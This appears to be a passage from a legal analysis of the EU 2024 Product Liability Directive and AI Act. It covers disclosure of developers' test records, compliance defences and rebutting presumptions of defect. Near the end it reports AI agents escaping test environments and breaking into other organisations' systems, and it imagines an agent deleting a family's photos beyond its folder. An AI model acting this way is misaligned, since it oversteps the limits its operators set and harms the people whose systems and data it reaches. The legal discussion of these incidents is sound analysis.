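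Neither Article 9 nor recital 42 appears to allow a court to order a developer to run a new test, such as putting 5,000 fresh questions about kidney disease to the model. The results of such a test do not exist until someone runs it, while Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal" and recital 42 extends this only to rearranging what the defendant already has. The German federal government takes a similar view of the rules in general, writing that they concern only evidence manufacturers already hold and create no new documentation duties.

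Regrading old answers is a less clear case. A developer might have stored the 40,000 answers but graded them only for politeness. Marking each one as safe or dangerous is "classifying" in the ordinary sense, and an automated grader could do it cheaply. But the lists in *PACCAR* required only facts such as a truck's year and price, whereas deciding whether medical advice is dangerous takes expert judgement. The developer could therefore fairly argue that regrading amounts to a new evaluation. The claimant would be safer asking for the answers themselves and having his own expert grade them.

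His expert might also run the missing test, if given supervised access to the version of the model that gave the advice. This is the nearest equivalent to the examination of the glass that an expert would expect in a case about an exploding bottle. It is an open question whether Article 9 covers such access. If the developer has already deleted that version, the expert cannot run the test.

### Which files are within reach?

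Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, lists design documentation, source code, training and validation data, and test reports as evidence that courts could order defendants to disclose. No court has yet applied Article 9 to an AI developer's files, but the article's wording suggests the following outcomes for records that concern the harm in dispute.

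| Record | Likely outcome | Developer's best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test transcripts | Disclosure | Volume |
| Incident logs | Disclosure with names removed | Other users' privacy |
| Red-team reports | Disclosure of the relevant parts | Trade secrets and risk of misuse |
| Internal risk memos | Contestable | Legal privilege, or opinion rather than fact |
| Drafts of published reports | Contestable | The underlying data are better evidence |
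| Source code | Contestable, except for narrow requests | Trade secrets |
| Model weights | Supervised access at most | A copy is unnecessary and a leak irreversible |

Raw transcripts are the easiest to justify because they show directly what the system did. Incident logs, which record complaints and failures after release, are almost as useful. If forty other users reported wrong dosing intervals, the man has good evidence that a defect is likely. (Some laws also require developers to keep logs.)

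Red-team reports may contain prompts that reliably defeat the assistant's safeguards, so disclosing them carries a risk that seldom arises with products like boilers or bottles. A claimant who asked the assistant an ordinary question about a painkiller does not need those prompts, so the developer could remove them and disclose the results. A claimant who argues that the safeguards were too easy to defeat would need to see the prompts, perhaps under a confidentiality order.

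Disputes over risk memos will often be about relevance. A memo in which a manager accepts a known failure could decide a negligence suit, but in a product liability suit the developer can object that the manager's reasons are irrelevant. A failure rate in the same memo, such as 3% for dosing questions, would still be evidence about the product. A court could order the developer to disclose the factual passages and let it black out the discussion of costs and release dates.

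Drafts matter most if they contain a finding that was left out of the published version. If the claimant already has the underlying data, however, an early draft mainly shows how candid the company was, which is weak evidence of whether the assistant was defective. The draft is much more valuable if the developer has deleted the data and no other record of the result survives.

Model weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. An expert cannot find the error about kidneys by reading them, so a court has little reason to order a copy when supervised access to the running model would be more informative. Source code is more readable. A rule that switches off the medical filter in long conversations might take up only a few lines, and a court is much more likely to grant a request for that filter's code than a request for all the source code.

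### Trade secrets and legal privilege

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Unpublished test methods could easily qualify. CMS notes that a court can still order disclosure of confidential information if the judge considers it relevant. The court then usually decides who may see the information and on what terms. Recital 45 suggests restricting access to documents, limiting the number of people at hearings, and providing redacted versions.

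Under the German bill, the court can classify information as confidential if it may be a trade secret, without first deciding that it is one. Those with access must then keep it confidential and generally may not use it outside the proceedings, even after the proceedings end. The court can punish breaches. It can also limit access to a few reliable people, but at least one natural person from each party and that party's lawyers must have access.

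Developers may be uncomfortable with this last rule. Freshfields raises the possibility of an *in camera* procedure, in which the judge sees the evidence but the opposing party does not. In its *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK) also calls for stronger procedural safeguards for business secrets. A serious objection to excluding the opposing party completely is that if a judge relied on a red-team report the man and his lawyers had never seen, they could not point out that the testers used a different version. Giving access to his lawyers and an independent expert would be fairer and still protect most secrets.

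Legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, is a separate ground for resisting disclosure. Recital 42 requires courts to protect it in accordance with EU and national law, so its scope varies by country. A letter from outside counsel on the developer's chances in court is clearly privileged. Copying a lawyer into a message about failure rates should not by itself make the failure rates privileged. Red-teaming commissioned by a law firm is harder to classify. The developer can argue that the tests were part of legal advice, and the claimant can answer that the developer would have needed them before release anyway. The claimant's argument looks stronger if the developer used the results to decide whether to release the product.

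### What national law decides

The 2024 Directive generally prevents member states from making their rules stricter or more lenient, but it does not regulate some matters of disclosure. Recital 43 lists several, including pre-trial procedures, how specific a request must be, evidence held by third parties, actions that seek only a declaration, and sanctions for non-compliance.

Under § 19 of the German bill, the man can ask for disclosure only after he has filed his suit. If his claim is plausible and the other conditions are met, the wording gives the court no general discretion to refuse. The enacted wording may differ from the bill, because the Bundestag's notice by Hausding mentions a recommendation from the legal affairs committee ahead of the October 2026 vote.

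In France, Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge order measures to preserve or establish evidence before any trial, if there is a legitimate reason. Article 9(7) of the Directive does not affect such rules. An early order could be valuable in a case about a hosted AI model, because the developer might replace the relevant version before the claimant is ready to sue.

French courts also rely heavily on independent experts. CMS writes that an expert has usually made technical evidence understandable, but that a defendant may now have to do this itself, sometimes against its own interest. For trade secrets, the Commercial Code allows the judge to read a document alone before deciding how to protect it.

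Outside evaluators are the most important third parties for AI. A developer may hire an evaluator to red-team its assistant and receive only a summary, while the evaluator keeps the transcripts. Article 9 applies to evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the contract entitles the developer to the transcripts, they are arguably at its disposal even though the evaluator holds them. The German bill's term, *Verfügungsgewalt* (power of disposal), fits this reading well.

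If the developer has no right to the transcripts, the claimant must turn to national rules on third parties. Section 142 of the German Code of Civil Procedure allows a court to order a third party to produce documents that a party has referred to, unless this would be unreasonable. The evaluator might object that it promised confidentiality or that disclosure would reveal its test questions to future customers. Because the evaluator is not a defendant, its refusal does not trigger a presumption against the developer under Article 10(2)(a).

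The same problem arises if the claimant sues only the company whose name is on the product. Suppose a pharmacy chain built the assistant on another company's general-purpose AI model. The chain may have almost no records of how that model was tested, and the model's developer is a third party to the suit. Suing both would bring both companies' files within Article 9, if the claim against each is plausible.

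### When does silence count against the developer?

Under Article 10(2)(a), the court must presume a defect if the defendant "fails to disclose relevant evidence pursuant to Article 9(1)". The German bill more explicitly requires a breach of a court order, so a developer that ignores a letter from the man's lawyer does not face this presumption, at least in Germany. According to the German government, the presumption is meant to give defendants an incentive to comply.

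A developer that refuses outright to hand over evidence has clearly failed to disclose it. Freshfields asks whether missing a deadline, or supplying evidence that the claimant cannot easily understand, would also count. On the second question, Article 10(2)(a) refers to Article 9(1), whereas the power to demand an intelligible presentation is in Article 9(6), so a badly organised file does not look like a failure to disclose. But Article 9(1) makes disclosure subject to all the conditions in Article 9. If the court has specifically ordered a readable version and the developer delivers encrypted logs, the claimant has a strong argument that the developer has disclosed nothing usable.

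A short delay should not be enough on its own to trigger the presumption. The presumption exists because missing evidence can make proof impossible, and a report that arrives three days late can still be used. Partial disclosure is a harder case. A developer might hand over 95% of its transcripts but withhold the one red-team report on medicines. Article 10(2)(a) does not require the claimant to show what the missing report contains, and it would make little sense to demand this of someone who has never seen it.

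Courts will also have to deal with evidence that may not exist. CMS expects judges to struggle to distinguish a claimant who has no proof from one whose proof is in the defendant's files. A developer may say it never tested dosing advice and so has nothing to disclose, but a court might doubt this if the developer's published report mentions medical tests. If the developer deleted evidence before anyone complained, the presumption is hard to apply because the evidence is no longer at its disposal. Deleting evidence after a disclosure order looks like a clear breach. If the deletion happened between the complaint and the order, the outcome will depend largely on national rules about destroying evidence.

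Old records can also help the developer. Chambers advises companies to review their retention policies so that they can still find the evidence they need to defend themselves, since some claims may arrive decades after a product reached the market.

The 2024 Directive has no express rule on whether a developer can repair a failure to disclose by disclosing late. If the red-team report arrives while the claimant still has time to use it, the presumption has largely lost its purpose, and a court could sensibly hold that the developer no longer "fails to disclose". But a rule that always forgave late disclosure would encourage developers to wait until they saw how the trial was going. National rules on late evidence will probably decide many of these cases, and a judge might penalize the developer for the delay.

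Article 10(5) also allows the defendant to rebut any of the presumptions, so a developer could withhold one report and still try to prove with other records that the assistant was not defective. But a judge would wonder why the developer had withheld the report.

A developer whose records are very bad may also prefer the presumption to disclosure. It would expect to lose the argument about the defect either way, and the claimant would still have to prove causation and damage. Withholding the records would also keep other injured users from learning what they contain. A company facing thousands of claims might therefore accept the loss of one, although Chambers is right that in a single claim defendants will have little choice but to comply or risk losing the case. National courts could counter this with fines or other sanctions, which recital 43 leaves to the member states.

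### Fishing and flooding

German business groups fear that claimants will use disclosure to look for grounds for claims they cannot yet support. DIHK argues that the rules contradict fundamental principles of German civil procedure and that companies will have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against this. The rules do change German practice, because courts there have traditionally expected each side to find its own evidence.

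The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, proposed two additions to the bill in January 2026. One would have expressly excluded searches for facts irrelevant to the claim. The other would have required applicants to describe the evidence as precisely as they reasonably could from the facts available to them. The federal government rejected both as unnecessary, arguing that the bill already ruled out fishing requests and that courts could reject vague requests because the claim must be plausible.

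Its second argument is not very convincing, because a claimant with an excellent claim can still make a hopelessly vague request. The proportionality test, rather than the plausibility of the claim, narrows such a request. The Bundesrat's wording would probably have done little harm, because it asked for only as much precision as the claimant could reasonably provide. A claimant cannot name a test they have never heard of, so one practical solution is to ask first for a list of the safety evaluations the developer ran on the relevant version. The developer can compile this from its existing files, and the claimant can then request particular records.

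The two sides also disagreed about cost. The Bundesregierung estimated that the disclosure rules would cost companies about 26,000 euros a year and the state courts about 35,000. It assumed that claimants would request disclosure in a tenth of cases and that each request would take a court 30 minutes on average. The Bundesrat thought both assumptions far too low, since claimants risk nothing by asking. For AI, the Bundesrat is surely right about the time, because a judge could spend more than half an hour just working out which version of a model a test report describes.

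Developers may instead disclose too much. Freshfields expects some defendants to "over-comply" to avoid the presumption, which could produce the flood of documents that CMS fears. Limiting the order to the dosing tests reduces this risk. If two million transcripts arrive anyway, the man can ask the court under Article 9(6) to make the developer sort them by version and subject. CMS reads this provision as requiring an accessible summary. The man should be wary of accepting a summary in place of the transcripts, because the developer would choose what to leave out.

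Flooding may also work less well than it used to. A language model can search two million transcripts for answers about painkillers much faster than a team of lawyers can, and an expert can then check the answers it finds. But if the transcripts contain trade secrets, the court's confidentiality order may prevent the claimant from uploading them to another company's AI service.

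## Does complying with the AI Act or a technical standard protect a developer?

A developer that complies with the AI Act avoids one of the four routes to a presumption of defectiveness, but a court can still find its product defective. That route, Article 10(2)(b) of the 2024 Directive, requires the court to presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory product safety requirement "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered". The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 46 that they wanted to reinforce the close relationship between safety and liability rules.

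### What the claimant must show

The requirement has to be mandatory, so a binding rule of EU or national law qualifies, but a voluntary standard or the developer's own safety policy does not. If the developer of the boiler controller promised on its website to test every update for a month but tested for only a week, it did not necessarily break a legal requirement.

The requirement must also concern product safety. The AI Act's copyright rules, for example, do not qualify, because breaking one does not make a boiler controller more likely to scald someone.

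Finally, the rule must be intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Suppose the developer broke a cybersecurity requirement by leaving the controller poorly secured against hackers, but the tenant was scalded because the controller misread a sensor, with no hacking involved. The requirement was meant to protect against attacks, so the tenant would need another way to prove the defect.

Proving the breach may be difficult too. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, without giving a figure. Proving that 97% accuracy, for example, was not appropriate is much the same task as proving a defect directly. This route helps claimants most when the requirement is specific, such as a rule that a system must keep logs.

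### Which AI Act duties count?

Most of the AI Act's safety duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as safety components in transport, AI for robot-assisted surgery, and software that scores exams or sorts job applications. The Act also refers to EU law on gas appliances, so a controller that enforces a gas boiler's temperature limit could well be high-risk. A companion chatbot or general assistant usually is not, in which case most of the duties in this table would not apply to it.

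| Duty for high-risk systems | AI Act | Could a breach trigger the presumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Article 15 | Yes, if the weakness relates to the harm |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | Probably, if a person could have prevented the harm |
| Ability to keep logs | Article 12 | Yes, according to recital 46 |
| Quality of training data | Article 10 | Probably, if bad data could explain the harm |
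| Instructions and information for users | Article 13 | Probably, if the missing information concerned the danger |
| Risk management, including testing | Article 9 | Disputed |
| Technical documentation | Article 11 | Doubtful |
| Quality management, conformity assessment and registration | Articles 17, 43 and 49 | Unlikely |

The dispute over risk management is the most important one for safety evaluations. Freshfields separates rules about the product itself, such as accuracy, from rules about the company's processes, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The firm doubts that breaking a process rule makes a product defective, because a badly documented product may still be safe. Yet in the same article, it gives the lack of a risk management system as an example of a breach that can trigger the presumption.

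The AI Act's structure favours the claimant here. Article 8 requires high-risk AI *systems* to comply with Articles 9 to 15, which include risk management, while a separate section covers the company's obligations, such as quality management and registration. Human oversight also looks misplaced among the process rules, because Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it. For example, a boiler controller without a working override lacks a safety feature even if the company's paperwork is good.

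A court could still reject a claim based on a trivial breach, because the breached rule must be meant to protect against the harm that occurred. For example, a missing signature on the risk file has no obvious connection with a scald, unlike a failure to test the controller near its temperature limit.

Under Article 9, the developer must test a high-risk system before release, using metrics and thresholds it set in advance. If failing to do this counts as a breach, a developer that skips its safety evaluations faces a presumption of defectiveness and has little evidence to rebut it.

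### Why can missing logs trigger the presumption?

The European Parliament and Council state in recital 46 that the presumption covers products that lack a legally required means of logging information about their operation. Article 12 of the AI Act imposes such a requirement on high-risk systems, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

A log for the boiler controller might show each sensor reading and each command to the burner. If the controller set the water temperature to 90 degrees, the tenant could see that command in the log. Without a log, she may be unable to tell whether the controller or a stuck valve caused the scald.

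Logging arguably fits Article 10(2)(b) because, although a log does not itself cool the water, it can help prevent accidents. If the controller had exceeded its limit for a few seconds on several earlier evenings, someone reading the log could have noticed and fixed the fault. Article 12 lists identifying risky situations as one purpose of logging, which connects the duty to the harm. Fairness is another argument for applying the presumption, since the developer chose to build a product that keeps no record of what it did.

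The recital concerns products that lack the means to log. If the controller kept a log and the landlord erased it, the developer has not obviously broken the rule. The recital also does not cover transcripts of safety evaluations, which record how the system behaved in tests rather than in the tenant's flat.

The AI Act requires developers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, but a claimant has three years to sue under the 2024 Directive. A developer could delete a log after seven months without breaking this rule and later need it to defend itself.

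If a court presumes a defect because logs are missing, the tenant may also still have to prove causation. Article 10(3) presumes causation if the damage is typical of "the defect in question", but the court has not identified what was wrong with the controller, so it is hard to say which damage would be typical. She may have to argue that causation is excessively difficult to prove, which is easier to show without the log.

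### The delay until 2027 and 2028

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before then. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

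The new liability rules therefore start almost a year before the duties for stand-alone systems and almost 20 months before those for embedded AI. Until those duties apply, a claimant cannot trigger the presumption by showing that a system breaches them. A product can hardly fail to comply with a rule that does not yet apply to it, and the legislature deliberately gave companies more time. Both points count against the argument that the AI Act already "lays down" the requirements because it entered into force in 2024.

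The later date covers many of the systems most likely to cause damage that the 2024 Directive compensates. A biased recruitment tool, which is a typical stand-alone system, mainly causes discrimination and lost income, and neither gives rise to a claim under the Directive by itself. AI inside a boiler, a lift or a surgical robot can injure someone. (Safety components in critical infrastructure are an exception, because they fall in the stand-alone group and can also injure people.)

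Under the AI Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties for such systems begin generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A boiler controller released in 2027 might therefore never have to comply with Article 12 if it is not redesigned, though AI developers seldom leave a product unchanged for long.

The postponed duties could still influence a court's view of what safety the public may expect, because Article 7 lets the court consider all the circumstances. If most boiler controllers already keep logs in 2027, a claimant could argue that the public expects them to. The developer could answer that the legislature postponed the duty because companies were not ready for it. That answer is stronger for missing logs than for a temperature limit that doesn't work, because the danger of scalding water is obvious without the AI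 Act.

### Which safety laws already apply?

Regulation 2026/1744 leaves other product safety laws in place. Once such a law applies, breaching it could trigger the presumption of defect for a product that reaches the market after 8 December 2026.

| Law | Possible AI products | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Gas Appliances Regulation | Safety controls in gas boilers | April 2018 |
| Medical Devices Regulation | Apps that help diagnose disease | May 2021 |
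| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumer products, such as smart toys | December 2024 |
| AI Act prohibitions | Harmful manipulation | February 2025 |
| Machinery Regulation | Industrial robots and automated forklifts | January 2027 (an older directive applies until then) |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Connected devices and many kinds of software | December 2027 for most duties |

The Medical Devices Regulation might help a patient whose melanoma the mole-checking app missed. It requires medical software to perform repeatably and reliably in line with its intended use. If the app called the same photograph harmless on Monday and suspicious on Tuesday, the patient could point to a specific breach concerning exactly the risk the app was supposed to reduce.

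The General Product Safety Regulation is broader but may add less. It is the only safety law that recital 46 names, and it requires consumer products to be safe, taking account of any ability to learn or evolve. It is less clear whether the regulation covers software sold on its own. Even for a smart toy, relying on this general duty in a liability suit would be almost circular, because a parent would have to prove the toy was unsafe before the court would presume it defective.

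The AI Act bans some AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm, and these bans may matter for chatbots that are not high-risk. Such a ban is arguably a product safety requirement, because it keeps dangerous systems off the market to protect people. The man whose companion chatbot encouraged him to avoid his friends could try to rely on the ban, but he would have to show the kind of manipulation it covers, not just that the chatbot was too agreeable.

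A newer ban might produce clearer cases. The European Commission notes that from December 2026, the AI Act also prohibits systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. If someone uses a banned app to make such an image and the person shown develops a diagnosed psychological illness, that illness is close to the harm the ban is meant to prevent. The 2024 Directive does not limit claims to users, so the person shown need not have used the app.

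### Do the duties on general-purpose models count?

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose AI models have applied to new models since August 2025. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that Regulation 2026/1744 did not postpone them. Developers must document their models and tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations, with some exceptions for open-source models. For the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate the models with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft.

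Nobody has yet established whether these are product safety requirements under Article 10(2)(b). Freshfields lists Article 55 alongside Article 15 as a source of robustness and cybersecurity rules that concern the product itself. That is reasonable for cybersecurity, but the duty to evaluate a model concerns the developer's conduct, since failing to test a model does not in itself make it less safe.

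A claimant could also have trouble showing that Article 55, which deals with systemic risk, protects against the harm they suffered. The AI Act defines systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. One man's kidney failure after bad advice about a painkiller does not seem to fit that definition, even if the same model advises millions of people. The claim would be stronger if a model escaped its operator's control and destroyed data on thousands of home computers, because that is much closer to the kind of harm the systemic-risk rules are meant to prevent.

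The duty to inform other companies may be more useful. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, a news analysis (Bertuzzi, 2024), suggested that a court might presume a defect if a developer failed to disclose a model's relevant limitations. Suppose a developer knew that its model often ignored kidney disease when recommending doses, but left this out of the documents it gave to the pharmacy chain that built the assistant. The missing information concerns the danger that injured the man. The developer could reply that the duty exists to inform businesses rather than protect patients, though businesses need the information partly to build safe products.

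Bertuzzi also expected claimants to find it much easier to prove a defect in an application than in a model, because the AI Act sets stricter rules for high-risk applications. This makes sense for high-risk applications. But few safety duties apply to an ordinary chatbot application itself, and a claimant may be able to invoke only the duties that apply to the underlying model.

### The Code of Practice

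The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk.

Under the safety and security chapter, a developer that signs the Code analyses four specified risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. It evaluates the model with methods such as question sets, realistic tasks and red-teaming. Independent external evaluators must also test the model unless an exception applies, such as when the developer can show that the model is similarly safe to one already assessed.

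A developer that follows the Code produces several evaluation records. It writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It then gives a Model Report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on these models. This report describes the evaluations and their results and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must also keep more detailed documentation and report serious incidents.

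The Framework should also name the people responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A claimant who knows who held each role can ask for that person's reports.

Because the Code is voluntary, departing from it does not itself trigger a presumption of defectiveness, but the developer must still meet its duties under the AI Act. The AI Office expected companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. If a developer skips the Code's evaluations and does nothing equivalent, a claimant can use this as evidence that it breached Article 55.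 That breach would trigger the presumption only if Article 55 is a product safety requirement, which is unsettled.

Full compliance with the Code may also do little to protect a developer in an ordinary injury claim, because a model could pass every test for help with biological weapons and still give dangerous advice about painkillers. A claimant might also ask who checked the results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results.

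### Why is compliance not a defence?

A product that meets every legal requirement can still be defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Article 7(2) lists the relevant safety requirements as one of several circumstances, so a court should consider compliance but need not treat it as decisive.

Compliance will be more persuasive when the rule addresses the specific danger. Suppose the law sets a maximum water temperature of 60 degrees, and tests show that the controller never exceeded it. This is good evidence about the controller, although the tenant could still argue that the controller heated the water too suddenly. A certificate that the developer has a suitable risk management system is much weaker evidence, because it does not show how hot the water gets.

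Article 11(1)(d) of the 2024 Directive provides a narrow defence for developers who prove that the defect is "due to compliance" with legal requirements. Recital 49 describes a case in which compliance was "precisely the reason" for the defect. Showing that a defective product complied with the law is not enough.

Suppose a national law against legionella bacteria required every boiler to heat its water to 70 degrees once a week, and forbade any device that cooled the water before it reached the tap. A developer whose controller complied with that law might have the defence if a tenant was scalded. If the law allowed a cooling valve and the developer left it out, the defence would fail, because the developer could have complied with the law and still prevented the scalding.

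AI developers will seldom be able to argue that the law forced them to make a dangerous product. The AI Act mostly requires results, such as appropriate accuracy or effective human oversight, and lets developers choose how to achieve them. It would also be odd to argue that a duty to make a product accurate forced the developer to make it dangerous.

### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal has published a reference to it, regulators presume that a high-risk AI system that meets the standard also meets the AI Act requirements the standard covers. The developer then does not have to prove to a regulator that its own method satisfies each of those requirements.

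The presumption is that the product conforms with the AI Act, not that it is free of defects, and the 2024 Directive has no equivalent. A developer can still show the court that it followed the standard, which may make it harder for a claimant to trigger the presumption of defect by showing that the product broke a legal requirement. If the claimant relies on an obvious malfunction instead, following the standard is only part of the evidence on whether the product was safe enough. Following a standard also does not satisfy Article 11(1)(d), because the law did not require anyone to follow it.

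For AI, these standards are late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. The delay to the high-risk duties was meant to ensure that standards were in place before enforcement began, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The legislature therefore did not regard the full set of standards as ready in July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists guidelines that the Commission still has to issue on parts of the rules on risk and quality management.

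Until the standards are ready, developers have no official benchmark for appropriate accuracy. This makes it harder for a claimant to prove a breach of the AI Act, and harder for a developer to show that it complied. A finished standard on quality management would mainly describe how a company should work, so it would be much less useful in court than a standard that set a test for dangerous medical answers, with a maximum failure rate.

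### Investigations and recalls

A recall or any other safety intervention by a regulator or the company is evidence for the court to consider, but under recital 34 it does not create a presumption of defect. This is sensible, because a developer that expected a presumption whenever it withdrew a faulty update would have a reason to leave the update in place.

The AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is the current example. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three other organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies volunteered some documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The AI Office's first requests to leading developers covered security,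 external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

The Commission later asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

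The affected organisations could not claim under the 2024 Directive because it compensates only natural persons and the incidents happened before its rules applied. Sources disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Lawyers told reporters that its research exemption covers testing, while people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

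The inquiry could matter in a later suit over a released product. Suppose a family buys access to an agent based on one of these models, and the agent breaks out of the folder it was given and deletes their photographs. A request for information would help them very little, because it shows only that the AI Office had questions. A formal finding that the developer had failed to assess the risk of escape would be much better evidence. It could prove the fact that triggers the presumption of defect under Article 10(2)(b), if the court accepts that Article 55 is a product safety requirement that protects against this kind of loss.

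The 2024 Directive does not make a regulator's finding binding in a liability suit. Under EU competition law, by contrast, a national authority's final infringement finding is binding in a later damages claim in the same country's courts. A family suing over the agent would have to persuade the court that the regulator's finding concerned the same weakness in the same model, or in one similar enough. The developer might answer that it had fixed the weakness before release, but it would then need test results for the released version.

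If the AI Office closes the inquiry without a finding, that probably won't help the developer much either. The office might have decided that the research exemption applied, which would leave open whether the model was safe. The companies' replies could be more informative than the outcome because they may contain unpublished evaluation results. A court could order a developer to disclose its copies if they are relevant to the claim.

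## What must a developer prove once a defect is presumed?

A developer can still win after a court has presumed that its product is defective. Article 10(5) of the 2024 Directive lets the developer rebut the presumption, and Article 11 exempts it from liability in certain circumstances even if the product was defective. The developer can therefore dispute the fact that triggered the presumption, prove that the product was not defective, prove that the damage had another cause, or prove that an exemption applies.

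The burden of proof differs between these answers. The developer only has to leave the judge in doubt about the triggering fact, but it has to prove that the product was not defective and that any exemption it relies on applies. If the developer of the boiler controller blames a stuck valve for the tenant's scald, the burden depends on whether the court has presumed the causal link as well as the defect. A developer can combine these answers, for example by arguing that the water was never dangerously hot and that, if it was, the valve was responsible.

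### Which answer fits which route?

| Route to the presumption | Contest the triggering fact | Prove there was no defect | Prove another cause | Prove an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to disclose | Yes, if the evidence was irrelevant or not at the developer's disposal | Possible, but the missing evidence weakens the case | Yes | Difficult while evidence is missing |
| Breach of a safety requirement | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Sometimes |
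| Obvious malfunction | Yes, usually the best answer | Rarely | Only as part of contesting the triggering fact | Sometimes |
| Excessive difficulty | Yes, usually the best answer | Adds little | Yes | Only if the developer can identify the defect |

It is unclear whether a developer can still argue that its product was safe once a breach of a safety requirement is proven. Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires, so a breach seems to establish a defect. Under Article 10(2)(b), a breach only creates a presumption of defect, which the developer may rebut. Wagner told the German parliament that the two provisions contradict each other and that the Court of Justice will have to resolve the conflict.

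Suppose the law limits the water temperature to 60 degrees and the controller allows 63. If Article 7(1) decides the case, the controller is defective and the developer needs a different defense. If Article 10(2)(b) applies instead, the developer can try to prove that 63 degrees is still safe. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to ask whether the broken rule sets a level of safety. A temperature limit does, so a controller that exceeds it lacks the required safety, whereas a controller that breaks a logging rule might still be safe. This reading would preserve the right to rebut in at least some breach cases, but no court has adopted it.

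On the obvious malfunction route, the claimant must prove that the malfunction caused the damage before the presumption applies, so a developer that blames the valve has to argue that at this stage. Once the claimant has proved her account, the developer would have to show that a controller can obviously malfunction, scald someone and still be as safe as the public is entitled to expect. In most cases the developer will have no realistic chance of showing this. It could conceivably succeed if, for example, a foreign intelligence service took over the controller, since few people expect a boiler to withstand such an attack.

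On the excessive difficulty route, any evidence that the product was safe also makes a defect less likely, so the developer should use it to contest the triggering fact. The developer does not need to prove that there was no defect.

### A safe product or a careful developer?

In a product liability suit, the court asks how safe the product is, though developers will be tempted to answer a presumption of defect with proof of how hard they worked. Suppose the developer of the medicines assistant tested it for eight months with twelve pharmacists, and it still gives dangerous advice in one out of fifty conversations about doses. A rival tested its own assistant for one afternoon but, through luck or good design, it gives dangerous advice in only one out of 100,000 such conversations. The rival would be in the better position in a product liability suit, even though the first developer would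 be in the better position in a negligence suit.

A presumption of defectiveness replaces the claimant's proof of the defect, so a developer can rebut it only with evidence about the defect. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) (C-300/95), the European Court of Justice confirmed that a claimant under the 1985 Directive does not have to prove that the producer was at fault, and the same is true under the 2024 Directive. Because Article 10 of the 2024 Directive contains no presumption of fault, a developer cannot rebut the presumption of defectiveness by proving that it was careful.

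Careful testing still has some indirect value. If a test found no dangerous answers, the judge needs to know whether it would have found them had they existed. Twelve pharmacists who know which painkillers harm weak kidneys are more likely to notice a wrong dosing interval than an automated grader that only checks for politeness. The pharmacists' qualifications, the choice of questions and the grading rules help the court decide how far to trust the result, but they are evidence about the assistant only insofar as they show how reliable the test was.

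A test gives the most direct evidence about safety when it reproduces the event in dispute. The developer of the boiler controller could feed the sensor readings from the evening of the scald to the same version of the controller in a laboratory. If the controller turns the burner off at 60 degrees every time, the tenant's case for a defect is much weaker. The developer of the medicines assistant could put the man's exact questions to the version he used. It would have to do this many times, because such systems can give different answers to the same question. If two answers in a thousand recommend the four-hour interval, the test may have confirmed the defect.

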